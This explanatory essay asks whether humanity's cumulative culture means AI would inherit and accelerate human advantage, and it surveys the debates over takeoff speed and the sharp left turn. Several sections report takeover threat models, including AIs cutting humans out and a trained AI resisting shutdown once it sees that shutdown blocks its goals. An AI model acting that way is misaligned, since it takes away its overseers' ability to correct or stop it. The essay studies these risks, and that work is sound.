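# Whether AI systems inherit and accelerate humanity's cumulative cultural advantage

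## Cumulative culture and the argument from human dominance

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could work out in a lifetime, such as how to make a sewn bark canoe or practice modern medicine. Some anthropologists and biologists attribute human dominance over other animals more to cumulative culture than to individual intelligence. This view, the cultural account, matters to the debate over artificial intelligence because a well-known argument for fearing AI is based on the rival explanation that humans dominate because they are intelligent.

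The argument from human dominance, at its simplest, runs as follows:

1. Humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI may become more intelligent than humans.
3. So AI may come to dominate humans.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem, after the apes that share ancestors with humans and now have little say in their own future. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes him stating the first premise, that human control over other species results from human intelligence. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), an essay on the risks of artificial general intelligence, names the argument "second species." The three lines leave out why a cleverer species would push the old one aside, so Ngo added that future AI systems will pursue large, long-term goals of their own, and that by default those goals will conflict with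 what humans want. The argument depends heavily on these additions, which can be disputed separately. The comparison with chimpanzees is meant to show only that a gap in intelligence produces a gap in power.

*Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 AI Impacts reference page by Katja Grace and colleagues on this argument for existential risk, lists several doubts about the first premise, that humans dominate other species because of their cognitive abilities. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. A calculator does sums better than any human but does not dominate anything, so "cognitive ability" is too vague until someone specifies which abilities matter. The cultural account challenges the premise directly, because it suggests that human dominance may come more from the capacity to communicate, and to store information in culture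 and artefacts, than from anything a single human brain can do.

### Henrich's thesis

The best-known advocate of the cultural account is Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard and author of *The Secret of Our Success*. He attributes that success to an unusual gift for social learning, which means acquiring knowledge or behaviour from others, by watching, copying or taking instruction, rather than by one's own trial and error. In lecture slides, Henrich (2016) wrote of the secret, "It's not our intelligence." In an interview with Maclean's, *Humans' capacity for culture is the key to our success*, he guessed that perhaps five per cent of what another animal learns comes from its fellows, and said this difference from humans explains why humans dominate the planet.

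Social learning accumulates only if enough knowledge survives transmission from one learner to the next. Transmission fidelity is the degree to which it survives. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) of Henrich's book explains that if a society passes on everything it knows, each lucky discovery adds to the stock. If it loses a share of its knowledge every generation, gains and losses eventually balance, and its technology stays at the level it has reached.

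Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna use the term "collective brain" for a population whose connected members jointly produce and store innovations. The metaphor implies that a larger or better-connected population should have better tools, even if its members are individually no cleverer than those of other populations.

Cassava, a starchy root also known as manioc, is Henrich's favourite illustration. Bitter varieties contain enough cyanide to poison people who live on them. An article from CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, describes how Amazonian peoples scrape, grate, soak and boil the roots, then let them stand for two days. Darna Dufour and colleagues found that the cyanide fell at every stage until almost none remained. According to Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of the day on this work. Yet the people who follow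 the recipe cannot say what it removes, and they give custom as their reason for following it.

In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich explains how people could arrive at such a recipe without understanding it. Raw bitter cassava tastes unpleasant and rinsing improves it, so people have a sensible reason to do that much. The harm from partly processed cassava is harder to notice, because the cyanide takes years to do its damage and a cook sees no link between a skipped step and an illness. But a household that happens to process its roots more thoroughly will be healthier and raise more children, and neighbours who copy its habits generally will copy the recipe too. When the crop reached Africa without the full procedure, people ate it improperly processed and developed goitre and other effects of chronic poisoning.

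The example is a little weaker than it first looks. The *Cognition and Culture* essay points out that the steps up to boiling remove most of the cyanide and have obvious effects, so people can learn them from ordinary experience. Only the later steps need the slower, blinder process, as Henrich largely concedes. Still, no individual could easily discover those later steps, and they matter for someone who eats cassava every day.

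The other illustration is the stranded explorer. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe a natural experiment that has occurred many times, in which a party of capable Europeans gets stuck in a place where local people flourish and starves despite having ample time to learn how to live there. Sir John Franklin's expedition left Britain in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, an extensive library and three years' food. Ice trapped it at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the main harbour's name means "lots of fat". All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised their children for at least 700 years, as Boyd notes in *Culture*.

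To eat in winter on King William Island, a hunter must find a seal's breathing hole under the snow and smell it to check that the seal still uses it. The hunter then probes the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler, covers the opening again with a bit of down as a signal, and waits in the dark, perhaps for hours, for the down to move. The harpoon has a detachable head on a braided sinew line. No trees grow there, so cooking the seal takes a soapstone lamp with a moss wick. Franklin's men had two years and the same brains as the Inuit, but did not work this out. In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen began the first of two winters on the same island. He sought out the local Netsilik Inuit and learned from them how to sew skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs. Amundsen and his crew survived both winters and went on to complete the first voyage through the Northwest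 Passage.

The comparison is imperfect because Amundsen had only a handful of men to feed, while Franklin had more than a hundred in country that supported people in small groups. But the same pattern occurs in jungles and deserts as well as on ice, and the survivors are often those whom local people took in. Animals provide a rough control. Henrich told Patel about an Australian expedition whose camels escaped; central Australia now has a large wild camel population. Camels can smell water a mile away, and their guts can handle toxins. Humans have come to rely on culture for much of what camels do biologically, and they struggle to survive without it.

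Neither example shows that intelligence doesn't matter. Boyd and colleagues grant that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning and in reasoning about causes and other minds, but they deny that this is sufficient. Their opponents, among them the psychologists Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker and the anthropologist John Tooby, hold that humans have an "improvisational intelligence" that lets them work out new solutions in new places, and that social learning then lets everyone who uses a discovery benefit from the effort that went into it.

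Boyd and colleagues argue that copying does not help a population if its only advantage is that it takes less effort than learning for oneself. Copiers at first do better than people who learn for themselves, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more people copy from other copiers, and when conditions change, what they copy is out of date. In their models the process stops only when copiers do no better than independent learners, which leaves the population no better adapted than one in which nobody copies. Social learning helps the population only if people use it selectively. They can learn for themselves when that is easy and copy when it isn't, build on improvements that others have already made, or copy the most successful person.

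### The 2004 model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out what happens when everyone copies the most successful person, and used the result to explain why Tasmanians came to have so few kinds of tools. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears. The Tasmanians had also lost tools they once made. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old, and bone tools vanish from the record soon after that. Henrich assumed that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everyone else and asked whether isolation alone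 could have reduced their toolkit this much.

In the model, N people are learning some skill, such as making bone points, and each has a skill score, z. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. The loss in copying, α, is how far the most common result falls below the skill of the person copied. The spread, β, measures how widely the learners' results vary. Most learners end up less skilled than the person they copied, but a few end up more skilled through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. Henrich represents the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail that statisticians use for extreme values.

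Two quantities then decide whether the average skill rises or falls. Learners gain by copying the best person in the pool instead of an average one, and for a Gumbel distribution the best of N people stands above the average by about β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Against this, they lose something in the copying. The typical loss is α, but the long upper tail pulls the average result up by 0.577β (0.577 is a mathematical constant, named after Euler), so the average loss is α − 0.577β. The change in average skill per generation is the gain minus the loss:

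change in average skill = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If this is positive the skill improves, and if it is negative the skill decays. To find the smallest pool that avoids decay, set the change to zero and divide by β. That gives ln N = α/β − 0.577, and so:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

For a fairly simple skill, with α/β = 7, the required population is N* = exp(6.423), or about 616 people. For a harder skill, with α/β = 9, it is exp(8.423), or about 4,550. Increasing the difficulty by less than a third therefore increases the required population more than sevenfold. *Chapter 13 Demography*, a programming tutorial on Alberto Acerbi's website, reproduces the model as a simulation of individual learners and gives thresholds of about 639 and 4,806, both within six per cent of the formula's values.

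N counts only people who learn from one another, so it is smaller than the census figure. Starting from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, Henrich excluded children and allowed for a division of labour between the sexes, which leaves about 1,000 learners for each skill, or 800 if the elderly are also excluded. With 1,000 learners, the simple skill gains about half a unit of β per generation and the hard one loses about one and a half. Simple skills can therefore improve while hard ones decline on the same island. This fits the archaeological record, in which Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer over the millennia when bone tools disappeared.

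Because N enters the formula through its logarithm, doubling the pool always adds the same amount, about 0.69β per generation, whether it goes from 500 to 1,000 or from five million to ten million. Copying fidelity has a much larger effect. Better teaching that lowered α/β from 9 to 7 would help a population reach the threshold as much as making it 7.4 times larger. But if copying were perfect, with α and β both zero, everyone would match the best person in the pool and the skill would never change again, because the errors that make most copies worse are also the only source of improvement in this model. If children learn some skills from their parents instead of from the best practitioner, skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same.

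A shrinking population could therefore lose its technology with no change in anyone's brain, but it is uncertain whether that happened in Tasmania. The values 7 and 9 are illustrations. Nobody had measured α or β for real crafts, though Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would. Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave things up for good reasons, such as grease on the skin keeping out the cold better than clothing, or seals and sea birds being a better source of food than fish. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, which is further from the equator and has similar food, used nets, bows, barbed spears, sewn clothing and bark canoes. Another critic suggests that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich answers that the other losses would still need explaining. Other critics doubt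 that population size explains such changes anywhere.

A better-documented loss occurred in Greenland. According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in the north-west, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost kayaks, bows and the leister, a three-pronged fishing spear. People remembered these tools but could not make them. They went without for about 40 years, even though there were char in the local streams, and their population fell. When migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once and the population grew again. This loss is hard to explain as a sensible choice to do without kayaks or as a lack of intelligence.

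### From human learners to AI systems

If the cultural account is right, the first premise of the argument from human dominance is at best incomplete, since a lone human in the Arctic dominates very little. The premise can be amended to say that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans accumulate knowledge across generations and populations and chimpanzees do not. Ngo's version was already close to this, since it traced human control of the world to complex societies and advanced technology, which intelligence makes possible. Under the amended premise, an AI system's score on a reasoning test matters less than how much it acquires from others, how faithfully it keeps and passes on what it learns, and how many systems can learn from one another.

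The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and train it on an enormous body of text, largely written by humans. The network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word, and a training procedure compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of adjustments, the weights store much of the grammar, facts and techniques in the text. Developers usually train the model further, for example on human ratings of its answers or on problems whose solutions a computer can check. The finished weights are stored as a file, which anyone who has it can copy exactly. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and working memory,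 and a company with enough computers can run a great many at once. What an instance learns during a task normally doesn't change the weights, so it is lost with the working memory unless something records it. An AI population is a large group of instances, of one model or several, that can exchange information.

Writers who take the cultural account seriously have drawn four quite different conclusions from it about AI:

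- Power belongs to whole societies, with their tools, institutions and division of labour, so no single AI system is likely to gain a decisive advantage, a lead in power large enough to override all opposition, merely by being smarter than any one person.
- Humans leapt ahead when culture let them keep what earlier animals lost at death, and since AI training never had that bottleneck, the human leap is no reason to expect a sharp left turn, a hypothesised sudden jump in AI capability that outruns the methods for keeping AI aligned with human intentions.
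- AI inherits human culture through its training text and can then add to it faster than people can, because copies of a model can share what they learn far more quickly than humans can teach one another, so the cultural account makes the danger greater.
- Language models are a means of passing culture on, like writing or the library, and the discoveries that make culture grow still have to come from people.

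## The case that power belongs to societies, not single minds

A human alone in unfamiliar country has little more power than a chimpanzee, as the deaths of Franklin's crew suggest. People can farm continents and fly to the Moon because of their societies' languages, tools, trade and institutions, which took millennia to build and which nobody fully understands. On this view, the argument from human dominance is wrong to compare individual minds. Humanity as a whole dominates chimpanzees, so an AI would have to outdo humanity as a whole, and one somewhat cleverer than a single person would have only about as much power as a clever person.

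*Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's thesis to AI, adds a reason why cleverness cannot replace inherited knowledge. Useful ideas are rare, and they look much like useless ones until someone tries them. Generations of Romans never came up with a numeral for zero, and western Europe took it from Arabic mathematics more than a thousand years later. The engineers behind the Moon landings budgeted for failed rockets. An AI trying to take over the world would have no earlier success to copy, so it would have to learn by failing, and people would notice the failures. The essay also puts the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none". This is a stronger claim than Boyd and colleagues make, and the argument would hold with a weaker one.

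### Leaps that happen only once

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, disputes the claim that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. He first compares individuals. Humans have brains about three times as large and do better on a wide range of mental tasks, though chimpanzees have better working memory and outperform humans in some maze video games. Humans can also learn language, rely heavily on social learning and cooperate unusually well within their own groups. These traits led to two things that chimpanzees lack: symbolic language, which can express and develop complex concepts, and technology that each generation improves.

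Vinding calls each of these a zero-to-one difference, and argues that it can happen only once. Physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent successor could only refine the predictions. Chimpanzees harvest no energy except by eating, while humanity harvests hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A later species might harvest more, but humanity is already increasing its harvest without one. Vinding applies the same argument to understanding, citing the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, and the novelist Ramez Naam, who notes that people can already calculate what physics would allow a computer the size of a solar system to do.

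Both differences arose between early and modern humans, over thousands of years, long after the human and chimpanzee lines had split. Early humans could presumably have learned physics if anyone had been able to teach them. Much of the gain therefore came from what people passed on to one another and from what they built. Someone who credits all of it to the individual brain will expect a comparable improvement in one machine to produce a comparable leap, and will overestimate the chance that a single AI suddenly gets far ahead of everyone else.

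Vinding also disputes the idea that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on a scale of intelligence, with AI soon far above both. In chess, a beginner has a rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882, and estimates put the best possible machine near 3600. Humans therefore span about 2,500 points, with only about 700 above them. Computers took more than four decades, and a millionfold increase in computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997. Vinding admits that chess is a limited game. Perfect play sets a ceiling in chess, but nobody knows where the ceiling is in engineering or persuasion, or whether there is one.

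Growth after the leap can still be enormous, which weakens the zero-to-one argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). A person from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, since nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas relates to its pressure. People in 1517 already had language, books and cumulative technology, so the gap came from five centuries of what Vinding calls "merely quantitative" improvement. An AI population that got a few centuries ahead would not need a third leap. Vinding's argument about where such improvement comes from is stronger.

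### Self-improvement through a whole society

In an intelligence explosion, AIs design better AIs at an ever faster pace. Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that companies, which are far more intelligent than any human, have already been improving themselves for years. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. Computing power grew enormously, but its doubling time stayed roughly constant. The first AI smarter than a person would still be much less intelligent than all the people who produced its hardware put together, so Naam expects it to be sought after as a worker rather than to take over the world.

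He backs this up with some arithmetic. Suppose that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and that a team somehow builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The AI can handle a design problem twice as hard, but that buys only √2 times the intelligence, so its successor is about 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. The successor manages a gain of about 19 per cent, and each later gain is the square root of the one before:

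total gain after the first AI = 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2

The process stops at double the intelligence of the first AI. In Naam's original post, which Gwern quotes, the AI's successor was only 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI. Naam got that figure by comparing the successor's score of √2 with the AI's score of 2, ignoring that the less intelligent team had already built an AI that scored 2.

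The conclusion depends on the exponent. If difficulty rises with intelligence to the power p, the total gain is 2^(1/(p − 1)), which is 2 when p is 2, about 1,000 when p is 1.1, and unlimited when p is 1. Naam acknowledges that a takeoff follows if the scaling is close to linear. He took p = 2 from approximate methods in computational chemistry, and nobody has measured p for designing minds. His calculation also assumes that each AI has the same working time and no extra copies.

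François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, made the more general case in a 2017 essay that MIRI quotes at length. He argues that a gifted person 10,000 years ago grew up with a language of perhaps 5,000 words and no writing, and achieved nothing that would impress people now. People with exceptional IQs today do not take over the world. Chollet concludes that people are limited more by their environment than by their brains, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions. He expects civilisation to build superhuman AI over a long time, and thinks no single AI will be able to build one more intelligent than itself, just as no single human can build an intelligence greater than their own. In his view, civilisation has always been improving its own ability to solve problems, and progress has still been roughly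 linear. He gives the example of physics, which he says advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before.

Yudkowsky's best counterexample is Go. Human players had built up knowledge of the game over centuries and passed it down from masters to students. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them all in three days by playing against itself, so a single system can sometimes outdo everything a civilisation has learned about a problem. *Limits to Learning* persuasively replies that Go is a simulation by design, so self-play supplies unlimited data, and that most of reality does not work that way. The dispute then depends on how much valuable work resembles Go. Programming and mathematics resemble it more than medicine does, because a computer can check many of their results immediately, while a drug trial takes years.

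Yudkowsky disputes the claim that progress is linear by pointing to the world economy, which has grown exponentially. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2022), makes a stronger case for a slowdown. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad allows that AI researchers would cope better than people with a growing stock of knowledge, but the remaining discoveries would be just as hard to make. Bottlenecks would limit progress further, since speeding up nine-tenths of a process can never make the whole more than ten times faster. But chips kept improving exponentially while research productivity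 fell, because the industry added more labour and money. Where AI does the research, developers can add labour by running more instances.

### One project against everyone else

Hanson's argument is more about where AI progress happens than how fast it happens. In 2008 he debated Yudkowsky about "foom", which Yudkowsky defines in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* as a jump in one AI's capability, within weeks or hours, that leaves it far smarter than anything else around. Hanson returned to the question in 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that for foom to happen, a small project would have to improve software faster than the rest of the world combined, while the rest of the world was also trying as hard as it could. If the project sold its improvements, everyone else would get them too, but if it hid them, it would give up the revenue it needs to grow.

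Hanson also does not think there is any one place to make the improvement. He thinks "intelligence" is a name for doing many mental tasks well, each with its own well-made parts, so a system needs thousands of better parts to be better overall. He compares the lone superintelligence to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and imagines forging one and waving it about in the town square. In the 2008 debate he made the same point by separating a system's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many smaller things it has learned. Twenty deep insights into architecture, each doubling a system's power, would multiply that power by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

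In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky argued that Hanson nearly assumed his conclusion by classing brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI as the same sort of event, because only self-improving AI can redesign the thing that does the designing. Hanson replied that his categories came from the economics of growth, where researchers had tested them for decades. Hanson was wrong about some of the timing, since in 2014 he still thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities, but the question about one project and its competitors does not depend on the date.

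### When the AI has learned the same culture

All these arguments work well against an isolated system that starts with nothing. Such an AI would be in the position of Franklin's crew, or worse, and greater intelligence would not supply the tools and knowledge it lacked. But the inference from "a single mind is weak without a civilisation" to "a single AI is weak against a civilisation" fails because it assumes that the AI is outside the civilisation and cannot draw on its knowledge.

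Hanson nearly made this point in 2008, when he told Yudkowsky that feeding raw data into a clever architecture would never be enough and that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Language models inherit those chunks through their training text. A language model is therefore more like Amundsen after a winter with the Netsilik than like Franklin, although text leaves out some of a hunter's manual skill. Chollet's point about tools also supports the opposite conclusion. If most human intelligence is in books, software and institutions, then an AI that can read the books, run the software and hire people through the institutions has access to most of it.

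Running many instances of an AI system removes the remaining contrast between one mind and a society. A company that runs a hundred thousand instances has something closer to a second population, whose members have all learned from the same texts. How much each extra copy adds, and whether copies with common aims would act together, are separate questions. Numbers alone guarantee little, since in 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated online. Yudkowsky takes his win as evidence that humans combine their thinking badly.

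Hanson's argument holds up better under this test than the others, because any developer can train on much the same text and build models that use the same tools. Inherited culture therefore does a great deal to help an AI catch up with humanity but gives it very little advantage over other AIs.

### Speed, concentration and control

Writers on both sides often fail to distinguish three conclusions: that there will be no sudden takeoff, that no single system will dominate, and that humans will not lose control. The arguments above support some of these better than others.

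Diminishing returns and bottlenecks affect how fast AI improves, but speed is weak evidence of how concentrated the gains will be. When Hanson suggested that a two-year takeoff might leave the world a year in which to destroy the AI, Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for that long before. Progress can be very fast without being concentrated, too. In a later restatement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expects the world economy at some point to go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which it might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. But he doubts that one project would take most of the gain. Slower progress can also be dangerous. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers modest accelerations as well as explosions, and warns that AI capabilities could still outpace safety research and society's ability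 to respond.

None of these arguments shows that humans would stay in control. Vinding says his essay is not an argument for complacency. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the futurist George Dvorsky and Naam disagree about fast takeoffs, but both worry about technology running out of control. Naam thinks this is already happening with malware and botnets. He puts his hope in spreading the technology widely. For example, cheap gene sequencing might help someone make a weapon, but it also lets doctors in the field identify a new virus quickly. Dvorsky doubts that such defences would hold against an AI able to hack them.

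Those who hold the societal view reply that an AI with access to a civilisation also depends on it. The AI needs chips, electricity and repairs, each of which requires thousands of specialists. *Limits to Learning* observes that a president or a film producer has little power without supporters. This is true, but presidents do have supporters, and some rulers have dominated societies that they could not have survived without.

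Hanson bases his version of the argument on institutions. Yudkowsky had objected that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not pull far ahead of one another than that AIs as a group will not pull far ahead of humans. He added that the group could then simply cut humans out. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily exterminate humans without endangering those institutions. That gives AIs a reason to keep courts and contracts, but a weaker reason to keep humans in charge of them. AIs' material dependence on humans may not last either. *Foom & Doom 1* points out that groups of humans build companies and reach the Moon without outside help, and expects that groups of sufficiently capable AIs would manage without humans. If so, AIs would depend less on people with each job they learned to do for themselves,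 though they would still depend on the civilisation that people had built.

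## The case that the human leap removed a bottleneck AI never had

A slow rise in AI capability would give people time to test each new system and correct its faults. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares of MIRI (2022) expects much less warning. He predicts that some team's AI will begin to generalise far beyond its training and will master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. Its alignment would turn out to be shallow in the same jump. Soares calls this a sharp left turn, and his main argument for it is that something similar happened to humans.

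Natural selection shaped apes for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an animal leaves through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because they enjoyed it, and in their environment that was enough to spread their genes without their ever aiming to. Humans can understand genetic fitness, but they did not start to pursue it, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Meanwhile, their abilities grew rapidly. With machines, humans can now fly faster and higher, and carry more, than any other animal, although natural selection never favored people for being good at building rockets.

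Soares argues that many kinds of training make an AI more capable because they teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, which helps with almost any goal. He argues that nothing comparable aligns an AI's goals with the ones its developers intended. Developers might train a system to accept shutdown in one video game after another, then find that it resists once it can work out that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goals. An AI need not redesign itself for this to happen, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning their brains. Soares mentions in passing that some people attribute the human leap to the invention of culture, but he chooses not to dispute this.

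### What dies with each generation

The AI researcher Quintin Pope developed that reply into a detailed argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). An animal's brain learns in a vast number of small steps throughout its life, but that learning is lost when the animal dies. The next generation inherits only genes, whose mix has shifted slightly because some animals had more offspring than others. Culture let each human generation pass on part of what it had learned. Progress could then become vastly faster without any sudden improvement in brains, because brains had been learning at that speed all along.

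AI development avoids this waste because training stores what a model learns in its weights, which developers keep. To recreate what happens in animals, they would have to let a model learn for a billion steps, delete it, make one small change to its design and start again. Researchers have tried milder versions, in which one process searches for good designs while another trains each candidate, but Pope says that a single large training run makes better use of the same computing power. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and whose record is therefore no guide for other carmakers.

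Developers do discard something by training each new model from scratch. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times the computing power of the one before, so there is little to recover. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + …, or about 11 per cent of what the latest one uses. If each uses three times as much, the figure is 50 per cent, so even perfect reuse would add only half as much again.

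Pope estimates that culture gave humans far more than that. Suppose a brain makes two learning updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years:

updates per brain per generation = 2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365.25 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

Suppose also that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting stock of culture:

1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 126,000

Natural selection makes one update in the same 20 years, so culture advances about 126,000 times faster, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

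The two updates a second and the one part in 10,000 are guesses that Pope meant to be cautious. His bigger assumption is that one brain update is comparable to one genetic update. If a brain update is worth r times as much, culture's advantage is 126,000 × r, and it disappears when r falls to 1/126,000. Pope thinks r is probably above 1, because brains learn more efficiently than selection does. But the two kinds of update have no common unit. Most brain updates concern one person's affairs, such as where they left a coat, while a genetic update changes the mix of traits across a whole species after those traits have been tested in every member.

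The calculation also treats whatever survives as a net gain, whereas in Henrich's model of Tasmania losses could cancel the gains. Even without the calculation, it is clear that culture changes faster than genes, since people went from stone tools to Moon landings with much the same brains. The size of the number matters because Pope argues that AI won't make a comparable leap, as its developers have no untapped source of gains anywhere near that large.

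### Was there really a bottleneck?

Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, considers this account of evolution speculative at best. Animals have many ways of passing on what genes do not carry. Parents teach and offspring imitate, mothers affect their young through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams for later generations. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the cortex respond both when the animal makes a hand movement and when it watches another make the same one. Kulveit thinks these neurons are a high-capacity channel for copying. If getting around the genetic bottleneck is so useful, and animals have found so many ways to do it, it would be odd if none before humans had made such a large gain.

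Pope replied that the channels through which animals pass on learning are already full. A young chimpanzee gets about the same head start from its mother in every generation, so chimpanzee ability does not increase, whereas the amount humans pass on keeps growing. Kulveit answered that animals could probably copy more than they do, but wouldn't benefit enough from it. Pope's reply is reasonable, but it changes the explanation. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn, so the human leap must have come from whatever made learning accumulate, which Pope says he was not trying to explain.

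Kulveit suggests that culture may have begun a second evolutionary search, with ideas and customs in place of genes. Once people passed on a typical idea more than once before it died out, ideas could spread, vary and compete across many brains at once, and persist after those people died. The search led to fire, symbolic language and trade between specialists. To show how this differs from widening a channel, Kulveit imagines a world in which reciting exactly the right 128 bits casts a spell that makes an ancestor 50 per cent fitter. The ancestors have always had enough memory for 128 bits, so their fitness jumps without warning when somebody stumbles on the right ones.

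If symbolic language was like that spell, some small change in how AI systems organise or exchange ideas might also have large effects that nobody would foresee by adding up wasted computing power. Kulveit does not claim to know that this happened, but he thinks nobody understands the origin of culture well enough to rule it out. A commenter on Pope's essay objects that farming societies pulled far ahead of other human groups long after all of them had culture, so removing one bottleneck does not explain both leaps.

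Kulveit also denies that AI systems waste so little. In 2023, a user could explain something new to GPT-4, open a new chat and find that the model had kept none of it. Chats still don't normally change a model's weights. This is close to Pope's description of an animal's life. The loss could be small, since much of what an instance learns may be of no use to anyone else, but the claim that AI never had the bottleneck is much better supported for training than for use.

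Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but finds another gap in Pope's argument. Science advances because people generate and share ideas, select the ones that work and build on them. Byrnes thinks Pope explains the sharing at length but leaves out the selecting and building. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would learn more mathematics without any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. Scientists also remove their mistakes from the next edition of a textbook.

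In January 2025 Byrnes thought that public AI models did not yet select ideas in a way that accumulated to any significant degree, so they still had a major transition ahead. He expected this transition to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, and allowed that unreleased models might already have begun it. This objection is stronger than Kulveit's because it does not depend on what happened in prehistory.

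### How much one example can prove

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest on views about AI held by the funder Open Philanthropy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected to the words "no evidence". He argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, it would be crazy not to expect AI to turn out differently. What did happen must therefore be at least some evidence about AI.

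In his rejoinder, Pope put the disagreement in terms of probability. Soares's inference works if the human leap was almost certain given some general tendency of learning systems to leap, and almost impossible without one. Pope thinks the leap was almost certain either way, because the bottleneck was enough to cause it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows what follows:

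new odds = old odds × P(human leap, if there is a general tendency) ÷ P(human leap, if there is none)

Suppose a reader gives the general tendency a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks it would have made the human leap certain. How much the leap should raise that estimate depends on how likely it was without the tendency. If it was certain anyway, the estimate stays at 20 per cent. If it had an even chance, the odds double to 2 to 4, or 33 per cent. If it had one chance in ten, the estimate rises to 71 per cent. Kulveit's objections are good reasons to think the leap was less than certain without the tendency, so "no evidence" is too strong. But a reader who finds Pope's explanation about as likely as not should become only modestly more confident in the tendency, and the human example then supports much less than Soares uses it to support.

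In a follow-up, Mowshowitz accepted that he had read the claim more broadly than Pope intended. He also agreed that if the human leap was bound to happen, people should argue about its causes directly, without appealing to evolution. He still could not see why the size of the disparity mattered. The rejoinder puts the disparity at about nine orders of magnitude, which matches the 1.26 billion brain updates before any loss in transmission. After that loss, it is five orders of magnitude. Pope argues that this size explains the leap. Everyone agrees that more learning produces more ability, which predicts that the present trend in AI will continue but predicts a leap in evolution, because so much learning came into use at once.

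### Two routes to a fast takeoff

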